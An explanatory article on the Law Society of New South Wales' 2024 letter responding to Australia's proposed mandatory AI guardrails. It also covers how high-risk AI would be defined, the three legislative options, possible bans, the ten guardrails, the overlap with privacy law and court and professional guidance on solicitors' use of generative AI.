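# The Law Society of New South Wales on Australia's proposed mandatory AI guardrails (2024)

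## What did the government propose, and how did the Law Society come to answer?

*Mandatory guardrails for AI in high-risk settings* is a five-page letter dated 27 September 2024. The Law Society of New South Wales, the professional body for the state's solicitors, addressed it to the Law Council of Australia, which represents the legal profession to the federal government. The letter is about a plan by the federal Department of Industry, Science and Resources to put binding duties on organisations that build or use high-risk artificial intelligence (AI) in Australia. Three weeks earlier, the department had published ten proposed duties, which it called guardrails, and asked the public which AI they should cover and what kind of law should impose them.

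The letter is short and mostly practical. It matters partly because the Law Society had argued in May of the same year that a single AI statute on the European model did not suit Australia, and the department was now asking whether to pass one. The subject is also current again, because on 10 November 2026 the government announced that companies building the most capable AI models will face mandatory standards and a regulator.

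### The case against relying on voluntary commitments

The guardrails grew out of an earlier consultation, which ran from 1 June to 4 August 2023 and drew over 500 submissions. The Australian Government's *Safe and Responsible AI in Australia Consultation, Interim Response*, published on 17 January 2024, reported broad agreement that companies' voluntary safety commitments were not enough for systems capable of causing harm. Industry groups wanted the government to strengthen existing laws or have regulators issue guidance, while consumer groups and academics were more likely to want new laws, perhaps a dedicated AI Act.

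The Australian Government reasoned that most existing law deals with harm after it has happened, but AI systems act so fast, and on so many people at once, that some of the damage may be impossible to undo by the time anyone complains. It was therefore interested in ex ante rules, which apply before a product reaches the people it could hurt. It promised only to consider such rules, and only for high-risk settings; low-risk uses were to carry on "largely unimpeded". In *Action to help ensure AI is safe and responsible*, the release he issued as Minister for Industry and Science, Ed Husic left open whether the government would amend existing laws or pass new ones.

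The government had heard that voluntary commitments fell short, but it began by working with industry on a voluntary standard. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources released the standard alongside the guardrails proposal in September 2024, and presented it as a way for businesses to get into practice before binding rules arrived.

The Department of Industry, Science and Resources made a fuller case in the proposals paper itself, *Safe and responsible AI in Australia* (2024). It argued that many Australian statutes put duties on the deployer (the organisation that uses an AI system) rather than the developer (the organisation that builds it), and that Parliament wrote many of them assuming that humans make the decisions. It added that people harmed by an opaque system may struggle to prove what went wrong, and that regulators can see little of how developers train their models.

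Several of the department's best-known examples of actual harm come from overseas, such as the American police who arrested an innocent man after a false facial recognition match, and Amazon's abandoned recruiting tool, which favoured men. Others involve Australians, including First Nations artists whose work was used to train image generators without their permission. The examples are evidence of real harm, but weaker evidence that Australian law at the time would have failed to deal with it.

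The government accepted comments from 5 September to 4 October 2024. *Taking responsibility*, a briefing for the law firm MinterEllison (Ornelas, Gordon and Mellis, 2024), reports that 275 submissions had been published by 17 October.

### Which AI would count as high-risk

The department proposed two categories of high-risk AI. The first covers systems with known or foreseeable uses, where the danger depends on how they are used. The second covers advanced, highly capable general-purpose AI (GPAI) models, such as those that power chatbots and image generators, where nobody can list all the uses in advance.

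For known or foreseeable uses, the department suggested six principles in place of a fixed list. An organisation would weigh the risk of harm to:

- (a) an individual's rights under Australian human rights law, where nothing justifies the interference, and under Australia's international human rights obligations;
- (b) an individual's physical or mental health or safety;
- (c) an individual's legal position, including through defamation, or something of similar significance to that person;
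- (d) groups of people, or the collective rights of cultural groups;
- (e) the wider Australian economy, society, environment and rule of law;

and then (f) how severe and how extensive those harms would be.

Much of the classification depends on principle (f). Almost any software could harm somebody's interests a little, so an organisation has to ask how many people a failure would affect, which groups would bear it, how likely it is, and whether existing precautions work. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources gave workplace examples: a tool that scans CVs and decides who is suitable for a job would be high-risk, since it can shut people out of work and discriminate between groups, while one that pre-fills payroll data from timesheets probably would not. Using facial recognition to unlock your own phone is not necessarily high-risk, but using it to help decide who gets a government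 service may well be.

The European Union and Canada had instead named particular high-risk uses, such as recruitment, credit and law enforcement. A list is easier to follow, but the department worried that it would also cover harmless uses in a listed field, and thought principles would adapt better as the technology changed. It asked respondents whether principles supported by examples gave enough certainty or a list was necessary, and whether the government should ban some uses outright. Defence and national security would be handled separately.

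The general-purpose category is less clearly defined. The department described it as covering "only" advanced, highly capable models, but a few pages later it proposed to apply the guardrails to all GPAI models, a much larger group that includes any model that can be used, or adapted for use, for a variety of purposes. The consultation questions suggest that the department had not made up its mind. It asked whether all such models should be covered, and whether a better test might be the advice of a scientific panel or the amount of computation involved, with 10^25 or 10^26 operations as possible thresholds. The department explained that it was reluctant to wait for evidence of a particular danger because, by the time anyone can foresee the harm from a general-purpose model, it may be too late to prevent it.

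The ten guardrails would apply to AI in either category. Their broad aims are testing, transparency and accountability. Developers and deployers would both have duties, divided according to who could best control a given risk.

### Three ways to turn the guardrails into law

The department set out three ways to give the guardrails legal force. The options differ mainly in how far they rely on existing statutes.

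Under option 1, each government agency would review the laws it administers, identify missing guardrails and have the laws amended to add them. Existing regulators would enforce the amended laws with their existing powers. This was close to the approach of Rishi Sunak's government in Britain, and its advantage is that businesses already know the laws and the regulators. But duties that apply before a product's release could be added only to regimes that already allow for them, such as the law on medicines and medical devices, so many developers would not be covered. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources also expected uneven results, because a regulator short of money or technical skill might give AI low priority.

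Option 2 would begin with a single framework Act setting out the definitions, the threshold for high risk and the guardrails. These provisions would not be enforceable until another law adopted them by cross-reference, a step the department called activation. Existing regulators would then enforce the adopted provisions, using the penalties in their own regimes. The Regulatory Powers (Standard Provisions) Act 2014 already works this way, with standard monitoring and enforcement powers that other Acts can adopt. The advantage is that every regulator would use the same definition of high-risk AI. But the framework would apply only as far as the laws that adopted it. If a law regulating lenders adopted the framework, for example, it would bind a bank that uses a credit-scoring model but might not bind the company that trained the model.

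Option 3 was a new AI Act that would cover the whole economy and be enforceable in its own right. An independent AI regulator would oversee it, either a new body or an existing one with wider powers. Because the Act would set its own scope, it could put duties directly on developers before release. Where an existing law already met or exceeded the new standard, that law would take precedence. The department took this idea from a Canadian bill, which left AI in medical devices to the existing rules for those devices. The drawbacks were possible overlap with other statutes and the time and money needed to set up a regulator.

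The department did not name a preferred option, but its analysis leans towards a new Act (option 3). It conceded that option 1 might need parts of the other two to impose pre-release duties across the board, and that option 2 would leave gaps in enforcement and might not reach developers. It thought "good legislative design" could reduce the main drawbacks of option 3. The difference between the options matters most for general-purpose models, because much of their risk starts with the developer and, as the department noted, most of the highly capable ones come from abroad.

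### How the letter reached the department

The Law Society responded to the consultation by contributing to the Law Council's submission, as it had done for the 2023 consultation and, in May 2024, for a Senate inquiry into AI. No separate submission from the Law Society to the department has been found in the public record. The Law Council draws on its constituent state and territory legal bodies when it writes to the federal government.

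The Law Society's Privacy and Data Law Committee contributed to the letter, and Brett McGrath, the Law Society's president, signed it. According to the Law Society's media release *New AI tech regulation doesn’t need a new wheel* (March 2024), McGrath had made AI one of his priorities as president and had convened a taskforce of technology and legal experts to advise on how AI would affect legal practice and the courts. The Law Society sent the letter to James Popple, the Law Council's chief executive, a week before comment closed.

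The Law Council of Australia lodged its submission on 9 October, five days after the official closing date. In a notice published later that month, *Introducing Mandatory Guardrails for Artificial Intelligence (AI) in High-risk Settings* (2024), it credited contributions from the Law Society, the Law Institute of Victoria, the Queensland Law Society, and its own Futures Committee and Business Law Section. With five contributors, any single argument in the national submission is hard to trace to the Law Society. Where the submission matches the Law Society's own document, the Law Society may have influenced it, but several groups of lawyers may equally have thought alike.

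### What the Law Society had argued before

By September 2024 the Law Society had been commenting on AI regulation for more than a year, and its position had been fairly consistent. It preferred principles to detailed rules, and wanted them to fit both Australia's existing laws and the laws its trading partners were writing.

The Law Society of NSW's fullest early statement of its position is *Safe and responsible AI in Australia* (2023), a letter of 17 July 2023 from Cassandra Banks, then president, to the Law Council. The Law Society opposed a standalone framework drawn up "without adequate consideration of existing frameworks". In the short term, it saw advantages in following Britain, another common law country, which was working through existing regulators with central coordination. It also saw merit in the European Union's risk-based method, but thought it might prove too rigid for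 such a fast-changing technology. On economic grounds, it argued that Australian organisations mostly used AI built by others, and that rules out of step with the rest of the world could hold back those hoping to build their own.

This letter differed on one point from the case the government would later make for guardrails. The Law Society of NSW thought a "detect and respond" approach could handle many AI risks without upfront restrictions or bans, provided that someone was likely to spot a significant harm promptly, money was an adequate remedy, penalties were substantial, and the chance of having to pay was high enough to make companies careful. Those conditions are demanding, and the government's worry about opaque systems and irreversible harm implies that they often aren't met in high-risk settings. The disagreement was therefore narrower than it looks, since someone who accepted the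 Law Society's test could still support guardrails for the worst cases.

The Law Society took a similar message to the NSW Parliament, whose upper house was holding its own inquiry into AI. It lodged a submission on 20 October 2023, and McGrath gave evidence on 11 March 2024. He urged the state to build on federal and overseas work rather than "reinvent the wheel". When a committee member raised prohibited practices, he answered that the Law Society had advocated a flexible, principles-based approach. He also encouraged the inquiry to start from existing laws and ask how AI fits into them. The Law Society's written follow-up of 11 April, *Artificial intelligence (AI) in New South Wales* (2024), records this exchange.

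The Law Society of NSW took its firmest position on a dedicated statute in *Opportunities and impacts arising out of the uptake of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2024), its letter of 8 May 2024 for the Senate inquiry. It did not consider a single statute like the European Union's appropriate for Australia, though it thought the government could borrow from the European work on levels of risk. It repeated its support for detecting and responding to harm. But it accepted that, once the government had identified the high-risk settings, extra guardrails might come through existing, technology-neutral laws or, "in specific cases, through dedicated legislation".

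## How did the Law Society want high-risk AI defined, and in what kind of law?

The department had proposed to define high-risk AI by principles, the kind of regulation the Law Society of NSW had wanted since 2023. The Law Society supported the approach but asked for more detail to accompany the principles. It gave advantages and drawbacks for each of the three options for the kind of law, but endorsed none.

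### Principles with examples attached

The Law Society of NSW thought the principles would keep the definition flexible, but it doubted that companies could easily comply with them as they stood. It therefore asked for a non-exhaustive list of practical examples under each principle, so a use missing from the list could still be high-risk. It suggested modelling the list on the guidance for the Security of Critical Infrastructure Act 2018, which puts security duties on the operators of assets such as power networks and ports.

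The Law Society thought examples would help developers design their tools and help organisations comply. It also pointed out that industries differ in their appetite for risk and in how they use AI to make decisions, and may measure an "adverse impact" differently. Because the guardrails would cover only high-risk settings, it saw little harm in being fairly prescriptive about which settings counted.

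The Financial Services Council (FSC), which represents fund managers, superannuation funds and financial advice firms, raised a case that supports the point about industries. In its response to the department, *Consultation on Proposals Paper for introducing mandatory guardrails for AI* (2024), the FSC noted that harm to a person's "physical or mental health or safety" might include harm to their financial security. On that reading, the principle would cover much of what the FSC's members do. A hospital applying the same words would probably never consider that reading, and one well-chosen example could make the meaning clear to both.

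The Law Society asked for little more than the department had already offered. The department had given a few examples and suggested that central guidance could include example uses. The Law Society wanted more examples, arranged by principle. It did not say whether they belonged in the Act or in guidance, though the comparison with critical infrastructure suggests guidance. The choice matters because a regulator can revise guidance quickly, but a court need not follow it.

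### Would examples catch less than a fixed list?

The department objected to a fixed list because it might cover harmless uses in a listed field. The department's own workplace cases are a reasonable test of whether examples would work better than a list.

Payroll software is the simplest example. In its summary of the European and Canadian lists, the Department of Industry, Science and Resources described the employment category as covering AI used in matters such as recruitment, promotion, termination and remuneration. Software that pre-fills payroll data from timesheets arguably concerns remuneration, so a list worded that way could cover it, even though the department thought it unlikely to be high-risk. The European Union addresses this problem by exempting some systems, such as those that perform a narrow procedural task or improve work a human has already finished. The Law Society's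 scheme would not need an exemption, because an employer that found no payroll tool among the examples would apply the principles and see that the likely harm was slight.

CV screening is easy to classify as high-risk, and listing it as an example would save every employer and software vendor from repeating the analysis.

Automated rostering is a harder case. The department thought it "could be" high-risk, for example where the system ignored an employee's caring duties and so made it harder for them to work. An example that just named automated rostering would cover a café's shift planner as well as a system that allocates hours to thousands of warehouse staff. A more careful example would set out the conditions that make rostering dangerous, but the employer would then have to judge whether those conditions applied, which the examples were supposed to make unnecessary. Examples avoid covering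 too many systems only if they are drafted narrowly and regulators treat them as illustrations rather than presumptions.

The Law Society's version also had two weaknesses. It asked for examples of high-risk uses but didn't mention examples of uses that aren't high-risk, although cases like payroll would reassure businesses most. It also wanted the examples sorted by principle, even though CV screening and payroll differ mainly on principle (f), the severity and extent of the harm. The FSC complained that the department had not explained how many principles a use must engage to count as high-risk, or whether a use that engages all of them but does little damage would count. A list sorted by principle would not settle either question, and might lead people to assume that one principle is enough.

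Other respondents suggested different ways to provide certainty. The FSC feared that the principles would capture every use of AI, but it rejected a more defined approach as too rigid and preferred non-prescriptive guidance with room for industry to regulate itself. The Human Technology Institute (2024), a policy institute at the University of Technology Sydney, proposed a matrix of factors in its submission, *Safe and Responsible AI in Australia*. An organisation would weigh a system's likely benefits as well as its harms, and consider whether the setting was generally high-risk. The institute also wanted developers and deployers to be able to ask an independent authority, such as a regulator, to review how they had classified a system. A ruling on the actual system would help an employer unsure about its rostering software more than a list of examples would.

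### Bans for harm that cannot be undone

Asked by the department about prohibited uses, the Law Society of NSW saw merit in banning AI practices whose risks nobody can mitigate, or that would do "unacceptable and irremediable harm" to individuals and communities.

This answer was more favourable than the Law Society had given before, but consistent with its earlier reasoning. Its 2023 argument for detecting and responding to harm depended on money being an adequate remedy, which it is not when the harm is irremediable.

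To avoid stifling innovation, the Law Society suggested that the government could make any bans through subordinate legislation, meaning rules that the executive makes under an Act. A minister can change such rules faster than Parliament can amend a statute, which helps when a new danger appears or an old ban proves too broad. The rules also get less parliamentary scrutiny, which the Law Society did not discuss. It also did not mention that an Act must first give the executive the power to make them. A new AI Act could do that once for the whole economy, whereas under option 1 Parliament would have to add the power to one law after another.

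The Human Technology Institute proposed a similar mechanism, in which a minister could use a legislative instrument to designate a system or technology as high-risk or prohibited. But its test was whether the technology placed an unjustified restriction on human rights. Lawyers are more familiar with that question than with whether a harm is irremediable, and courts have been answering versions of it for decades.

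For possible candidates, the Law Society of NSW referred the Law Council to Article 5 of the EU AI Act. It listed eight prohibited practices, some of them subject to exceptions:

- subliminal techniques that distort people's behaviour and cause significant harm;
- exploiting vulnerabilities such as age, disability or poverty to similar effect;
- social scoring that leads to disproportionate or unrelated penalties;
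- predicting whether a person will commit a crime, except in support of a human assessment based on verifiable facts;
- indiscriminate or untargeted scraping of the web to build facial recognition databases;
- emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, except for medical or safety reasons;
- using biometric data to infer characteristics such as race, politics or religion;
- live biometric identification in public places by police, outside a few narrow purposes such as finding abducted people.

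The Law Society suggested that the list might be instructive for Australia, but did not propose copying it. Its main concern was drafting. It argued that any ban should define the practice precisely and explain why the risk is unacceptable, so that organisations could not exploit loose wording at their users' expense. It thought "indiscriminate", "untargeted" and emotion recognition were all open to interpretation.

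The criticism is only partly fair to the European legislators. The Law Society took its list from a legal publisher's practice note, and the Act's scraping ban does not use the word "indiscriminate". The legislators also defined an emotion recognition system as one that identifies or infers people's emotions or intentions from their biometric data. But the Law Society had a point about "untargeted", which the legislators left undefined. A company that scrapes photographs of everyone in one profession could argue that its scraping is targeted.

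### No answer on general-purpose models

The Law Society of NSW did not address the department's questions about general-purpose AI, such as whether the guardrails should apply to every model. Canada's bill would have applied guardrails to every general-purpose model, while the European Union imposed minimum duties on all of them and further duties on those posing "systemic risk".

The Law Society's proposal for defining high-risk AI does not fill this gap, because examples of high-risk uses help little with a model whose uses nobody can list in advance.

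The Law Society of New South Wales' *Productivity Commission Interim Report* (2025), a letter to the Law Council, gives some idea of how the Law Society might have answered. Writing about an inquiry by the Productivity Commission, the federal government's independent economic adviser, it argued that the law should regulate uses of AI and not the technology itself. The FSC had likewise told the department in 2024 that guardrails should depend on the use and not the model. Under a strict version of this approach, the guardrails wouldn't apply to a model's developer until somebody used the model for a high-risk purpose, and the department had warned that by then it might be too late for prevention. But the Law Society wrote the letter a year later about different proposals, so its silence in 2024 may have had another cause.

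### For and against the three options

The Law Society of NSW wanted the guardrails to be backed by legislation, whichever option the government chose. It thought legislation would give organisations an incentive to comply while keeping the guardrails flexible. Its model was the Australian Privacy Principles, which are broad rules on handling personal information. They have legal force under the Privacy Act 1988, and guidance helps organisations interpret them.

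The comparison arguably favours option 3, although the Law Society did not present it that way. The Privacy Act is enforceable on its own, applies across many industries and has a dedicated regulator, the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner. The framework law in option 2 would have had none of those features until other statutes adopted it.

The Law Society said that option 1, amending existing laws one by one, would reduce the risk of inconsistency and duplication but take a long time. The department also expected it to take a long time, and to limit duplication at least for businesses that operate in a single sector. But it thought option 1 would make the existing gaps and inconsistencies worse, because each agency could write the guardrails differently. The two positions are compatible if the Law Society meant consistency between the AI rules and the other rules within a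 sector, such as those a bank already follows. The department's point is stronger for a company that sells the same software to banks, hospitals and employers.

The Law Society called option 2, a framework law, a "middle-ground approach". It liked adapting existing regimes and giving existing regulators more power to deal with high-risk AI, but warned that a framework law was unlikely to reach developers or areas that no existing law covers. The warning matches the department's own analysis. The new powers are less certain, because regulators would gain them only if Parliament did more than adopt the framework when it amended their laws. The Law Society also left out what may be the best argument for option 2, a single set of definitions for every regulator, even though it had praised consistent definitions a few lines earlier. It criticised only option 1 for being slow, although the department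 expected option 2 to take time too, because several agencies would have to agree to reform their laws together.

The Law Society's position changed most on option 3, a new AI Act. In May it had thought a single statute inappropriate, but it now accepted that an AI Act might bring Australia closer to the "broader global scheme", partly because this one would cover only high-risk settings. It objected that the Act would probably overlap with existing laws and might need frequent amendment. The department's plan to give precedence to equally strict sector laws partly addresses the overlap. The Law Society's own remedy for frequent amendment was subordinate legislation, which could keep other parts of the Act up to date if it could do so for bans.

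### What became of the foreign models

The Law Society of NSW based its case for international consistency on the EU AI Act and Britain's plan for a standalone AI Act, neither of which was fully settled. European leaders had signed the EU Act into law only in June 2024. According to the Department of Industry, Science and Resources paper, its bans would apply six months after it came into force, its transparency rules for general-purpose models after twelve months, and its high-risk duties after as many as 36. Even the bans did not take effect until 2 February 2025, after the Law Society wrote, and that November the European Commission proposed postponing the high-risk duties.

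The British plan was also narrower than the Law Society implied. In the King's Speech of July 2024, Keir Starmer's new government promised requirements for developers of the most powerful AI models, rather than for every high-risk use of AI in the economy. By the end of 2025, it had not introduced a bill to impose them.

Canada's Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, the bill on which the department had modelled option 3, lapsed when Parliament was prorogued in January 2025.

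A new Australian Act would still have helped companies that also sell into Europe. But of the three foreign models, only the European one had become law, and the Law Society had previously thought it too rigid for Australia.

### The Law Council and other respondents

The Law Council of Australia, the national body, was more willing to rule out a comprehensive "AI Act", which it opposed in its 2023 submission, also called *Safe and Responsible AI in Australia*. It wanted the government to expand current laws and pass new, targeted ones where necessary, and it thought a voluntary code was not enough.

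The Law Council of Australia maintained this position in October 2024, in milder terms. It suggested that mandatory guardrails across the whole supply chain could reduce harm, "rather than a comprehensive AI-specific Act at this early stage". Its summary of the submission, *Introducing Mandatory Guardrails for AI in High-risk Settings* (2024), also endorsed the department's emphasis on prevention.

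The Law Council's position was closer to option 3 than the phrase suggests. It saw merit in limiting AI-specific laws to high-risk and general-purpose AI, the categories the department proposed to regulate, until a fuller review could take place. It also wanted guardrails at every stage from development to use. Existing laws often do not cover developers, so such broad guardrails would probably need some new legislation with its own powers.

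Opinion among other respondents was divided, though a handful of submissions out of hundreds is no guide to the balance:

- The FSC chose option 2, with a light touch. It believed this would avoid updating each regulatory regime individually, but the department's version depended on amending other laws to give the framework effect.
- The Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC), the corporate regulator, thought options 1 and 2 would make it clearer which regulator was responsible for what. In ASIC's *Introducing mandatory guardrails for AI in high-risk settings* (2024), it accepted that option 3 might regulate the supply chain more efficiently, but expected complications for regulators, organisations and consumers.
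- The Human Technology Institute considered either option 2 or option 3 suitable, given careful drafting.
- The National Environmental Law Association (NELA) supported a cross-economy Act. NELA's *Submission on the Safe and Responsible AI for Australia* presented this as the best way to give environmental harm proper weight, and asked for a separate principle on the environment.

The Law Society soon moved back towards relying on existing law. In a letter of 12 November 2024, less than seven weeks after its comments on the guardrails, it agreed with regulating AI gradually, sector by sector. By September 2025 it agreed with the Productivity Commission that AI-specific regulation should be a "last resort", and wanted the government to fill any gaps in technology-neutral terms. It still repeated its 2024 passage on bans almost word for word.

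Two weeks later the Law Council of Australia gave its own response to the Productivity Commission, which had also recommended pausing work on the guardrails. *Harnessing data and digital technology* (2025) too accepted that AI-specific regulation should be a last resort, and the Law Council again opposed a comprehensive Act. But it rejected the pause and urged the government to continue with mandatory guardrails "as a priority".

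## What did it ask of the ten guardrails, and what did the proposal mean for lawyers?

The Law Society opposed none of the ten guardrails. It commented on each, usually in a sentence or two, and mostly asked for more detail. It noted that nine were identical to duties in the department's voluntary standard. The exception was the tenth, conformity assessment, a check that a system meets the other nine. The voluntary standard broadly matched outside frameworks such as ISO 42001, an international standard for managing AI inside an organisation.

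| Guardrail | The Law Society's comment |
|---|---|
| 1. Publish an accountability process | The process should follow best practice |
| 2. Set up a process to identify and reduce risks | Organisations need specific examples, especially those that are the final users of a system |
| 3. Protect systems and manage data quality and provenance | Guidance should set benchmarks for data quality, provenance and security |
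| 4. Test before release and monitor afterwards | Accredited people should do the ongoing testing and report results to an accountable authority in the organisation |
| 5. Make human control or intervention possible | Supported |
| 6. Tell people about AI-enabled decisions, interactions and content | Supported, but the government should clarify how this fits with the privacy Bill |
| 7. Let affected people challenge uses and outcomes | Clear guidelines should ensure timely handling and clear communication |
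| 8. Share information along the supply chain | Transparency makes regulation more robust |
| 9. Keep records so that others can check compliance | Records should meet external standards, such as the federal and NSW archives laws |
| 10. Assess and certify conformity | An accredited third party, government entity or regulator should do it, using standardised measures |

A few of these comments would have been little help in drafting the law. "Best practice" leaves open whose practice is best, and the two archives laws deal with government records, so they are an odd guide for a private software company. The comments on guardrails 2, 4 and 10 matter more.

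### Testing by accredited people

Under guardrail 4, an organisation would test a system against measurable standards before release and keep monitoring it afterwards. For instance, the developer of a facial recognition system would check its accuracy for different social groups. The department did not say what qualifications the testers should have. The Law Society wanted "persons with accreditation in the subject matter" to do the ongoing testing.

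It's not clear which subject the Law Society meant. A radiologist can tell when a diagnostic tool has misread a scan, but may not know how to measure whether the tool is getting worse over time. A software tester may know how to measure that, but not how to recognise a misread scan. The letter names no accreditation scheme for either.

The request about reporting was easier to meet and arguably more useful. The department made the organisation accountable and required clear reporting lines, but didn't require test results to reach anyone in particular. A bank's data team might notice that a credit model was becoming less accurate for one group of customers and have no power to withdraw it. Under the Law Society's version, the team would have to tell somebody accountable for the system.

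### Who should carry out the conformity assessment?

Guardrail 10 would have required a conformity assessment before a high-risk system went on the market, and periodically afterwards. The assessor would work from the organisation's accountability process and its records, including test results, the origins of the data and the system's known limitations. The organisation would receive a certificate it could show the public. Retraining the system, or changing it in a way that significantly affected compliance, would trigger a new assessment.

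The Department of Industry, Science and Resources did not settle who the assessor would be, but suggested developers, a third party, or a government entity or regulator. The Law Society wanted to rule out self-assessment.

The letter doesn't give its reasons, but there are good ones. A company that assesses its own product has an interest in passing it, because it wants to sell it, and customers may not realise that the company issued the certificate itself. Regulators would also see little of how developers train their models unless they asked for the records.

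The main objection is that there may not be enough assessors. The department questioned whether enough organisations had the right expertise, and said the government might need different arrangements in the short and long term. The Law Society's request for accredited testers would make the shortage worse, since testers and assessors would probably come from the same small pool of specialists.

Cost is a problem too, especially for small firms. The department warned that record-keeping alone could be "a major compliance burden", and suggested that small and medium-sized businesses might keep less detailed documents. An outside assessor's fee would add to the cost. A recruitment firm with 30 staff might have to pay for a new assessment each time it retrained a CV-screening tool on its own past placements. The Law Society proposed no exemption or phase-in for such firms.

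The Law Society's request also went further than Article 43 of the EU AI Act, which lets the providers of most listed high-risk systems, including recruitment tools, assess those systems themselves. It wanted Australian rules to work alongside those of other countries, but didn't mention this difference.

The letter treats all high-risk systems alike. The case for outside assessment is strongest where a failure would do severe harm that the victims might not notice. A law could have started with those systems and added others as more assessors became available.

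### Risk management for systems with many uses

The department wanted organisations to assess risk one use at a time. The Law Society pointed out that this is difficult for a system with several uses, and asked for specific examples of risk management processes, particularly for an organisation that is the "final end user" of a system. The phrase is confusing, because the guardrails did not apply to end users. The Law Society presumably meant a business that buys a finished system and uses it, which the department would have called a deployer.

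The department's partial answer was that the developer of a general-purpose model would deal with the risks of all its clients' foreseeable uses, and each client would assess the risks of its own uses. That works well for a client with one use, but an insurer might license a chatbot and let staff use it to draft emails, summarise medical reports and suggest which claims to pay. The insurer would have to recognise that the claims work carries a different level of risk, and notice if staff began treating the medical summaries as decisions.

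The department referred organisations to international standards that set out methods for this kind of assessment. A small business would probably learn more from seeing how a similar business had done it. The request for examples was also the easiest to grant, because the government could have published them without changing any of the duties.

### The overlap with privacy law

Under Guardrail 6, organisations would have to tell people when AI made or informed a decision relevant to them, and when they were dealing directly with an AI system. Organisations would also have to make their best efforts to ensure that AI-generated content was detectable.

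The first duty overlapped with the Privacy and Other Legislation Amendment Bill 2024, which proposed that privacy policies disclose the use of personal information in automated decisions. The department acknowledged the overlap but didn't explain how the two duties would fit together, so the Law Society asked it to explain.

The Bill became law on 10 December 2024, as MinterEllison's *OAIC seeks feedback on automated decision making* records. The disclosure duty starts two years later, on 10 December 2026. The Office of the Australian Information Commissioner (OAIC) confirms that date in the OAIC's *Automated Decision-Making Transparency Obligation (APP 1)* (2026), an issues paper. The duty applies when:

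- an organisation has arranged for a computer program to make a decision, or to do something "substantially and directly related" to making it;
- the decision could reasonably be expected to significantly affect someone's rights or interests, for better or worse;
- the program uses that person's personal information.

The privacy policy must then list the kinds of personal information and decisions involved. It must separate decisions the program makes alone from those it helps a person make.

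This duty is broader than guardrail 6 in one way. It can cover ordinary software as well as AI, even where a person makes the final decision, as HopgoodGanim Lawyers' *The looming December 2026 privacy changes* explains. But it gives individuals much less. The OAIC describes it as "less onerous" than a Western Australian law that took effect on 1 July 2026. Organisations covered by the state law must notify the people affected, explain the automation on request and let them ask for human intervention. The federal law doesn't require organisations to notify people or give people a right to contest a decision.

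The guardrails would have required an employer that screens CVs with AI to tell applicants about the tool and give them a way to challenge the result. Under the Privacy Act, the employer can instead disclose the practice in its privacy policy, which few applicants are likely to read.

Some evidence suggests that a duty to publish doesn't guarantee disclosure. In October 2025 the OAIC reviewed 23 government agencies that had legal authority to automate decisions and were already subject to publication rules under freedom of information law. Only 17% disclosed that they automated decisions. Outside sources suggested that another 9% did so without disclosing it. The OAIC could not tell whether the remaining 74% were automating decisions, and some may not have been.

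The OAIC published its material on the new duty on 30 September 2026 (*New resources on transparency for use of AI and automated decision-making*, 2026), which left organisations about ten weeks to apply it.

### Where the proposal would have touched legal work

The letter makes no request about lawyers' own use of AI, such as an exemption or special rules for law firms, although the proposal could have affected legal work in several ways.

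One principle concerned harm to a person's legal position. A legal aid office that used AI to decide who qualifies for a lawyer could well come under it, but a firm that used AI to tidy up a letter probably would not.

The department's table of high-risk uses in Europe and Canada also listed the administration of justice, describing systems used to make a determination about an individual in a court or tribunal, such as those that evaluate facts, evidence and submissions. This category seems aimed at tools for judges and tribunal members rather than solicitors. The department was only asking whether the foreign categories suited Australia, so even a court's own system might not have been covered.

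Law firms could also have had duties because the department's definitions were broad. A deployer was anyone who used an AI system to provide a product or service, which would include a firm using AI on client work. A developer included anyone who trained or adapted a model. The Victorian Legal Services Board and Commissioner's *Statement on the use of artificial intelligence in Australian legal practice* (2024) mentions practices already building in-house language models with their own data. If such a model had counted as high-risk or general-purpose AI, the firm might have needed a conformity assessment, and under the Law Society's version it could not have done the assessment itself.

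### What the Law Society told solicitors

The Law Society dealt with lawyers' use of AI separately, through its work with the courts and its guidance to members. Its AI taskforce, whose members included judicial officers, contributed to the Supreme Court of NSW's first rules on generative AI. The court issued them as Practice Note SC Gen 23 on 21 November 2024, eight weeks after the letter.

The next day, in the Law Society of NSW's *Supreme Court AI guidance to safeguard justice* (2024), McGrath welcomed the note as protection against fictitious case citations and contaminated witness statements. The court made small changes after hearing from the profession, and the revised note took effect on 3 February 2025. The District Court of NSW's *Generative AI Practice Note* (2024) adopts the rules for that court too. The main ones are:

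- **Evidence:** nobody may use generative AI to write or rephrase affidavits, witness statements or character references, and each must state that AI did not generate its content. Preparatory work is allowed.
- **Expert reports:** experts need the court's permission before using AI to draft any part of a report.
- **Written submissions:** authors who use AI must verify that every citation exists, is accurate and is relevant, and they can't rely solely on AI to check.
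- **Restricted material:** documents such as those produced under subpoena can go into an AI program only if they stay in a controlled environment, are used only for that case and don't train a model.

Lawyers may still use AI for chronologies, summaries and draft submissions. The court regulated particular documents and tasks, so a solicitor can usually tell which rule applies without working out whether a system is high-risk.

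On 6 December 2024 the Law Society issued a joint statement with the legal profession regulators in Victoria and Western Australia. It applied lawyers' existing duties, such as confidentiality, competence, independent advice and fair costs, to their use of AI. The Victorian Legal Services Board and Commissioner summarised the statement as advising lawyers to limit AI to lower-risk tasks, such as the first draft of an email, and to avoid it for higher-risk ones, such as translating legal advice. Where necessary or when court rules require it, lawyers should also tell clients and courts how they have used AI.

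The most detailed advice is in the Law Society of NSW's *A solicitor's guide to responsible use of artificial intelligence* (2026), which it updated in January 2026. The guide works through the professional conduct rules:

- **Competence:** solicitors are responsible for the accuracy of their advice, wherever they did the research.
- **Confidentiality:** putting client information into a publicly available AI system is like putting it in the public domain, and may cost the client legal privilege.
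- **Duty to the court:** solicitors must check anything they present and must not mislead the court, even by accident. The guide mentions a Victorian case over inaccurate citations that led the regulator to vary a lawyer's practising certificate.
- **Supervision:** senior lawyers must make sure that someone with enough experience reviews AI output.

The guide illustrates the need for supervision with a 2025 Federal Court case, *Murray v Victoria*. A junior solicitor working remotely had relied on Google Scholar for footnotes, and most of the sources did not exist or were wrongly cited. The court found that she had not taken enough care and that poor supervision had contributed. The guide also says that if AI halves the time a task takes, a client who pays by the hour should see the saving in the bill.

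Parts of the guide are dated. It gives Google Bard as an example of a chatbot, although Google renamed it Gemini in 2024. It also describes generative AI as learning from what users enter and disclosing it to others, which is true of only some services. The practice note is more precise because it focuses on what the particular platform does with the data.

The guide's checklist for buying AI tools resembles the guardrails. It suggests testing a tool before adoption, continuing to test it against benchmarks, keeping records and having skilled people review the output. Most of the checklist advises firms to "consider" a step, and nobody outside the firm has to check whether it was taken.

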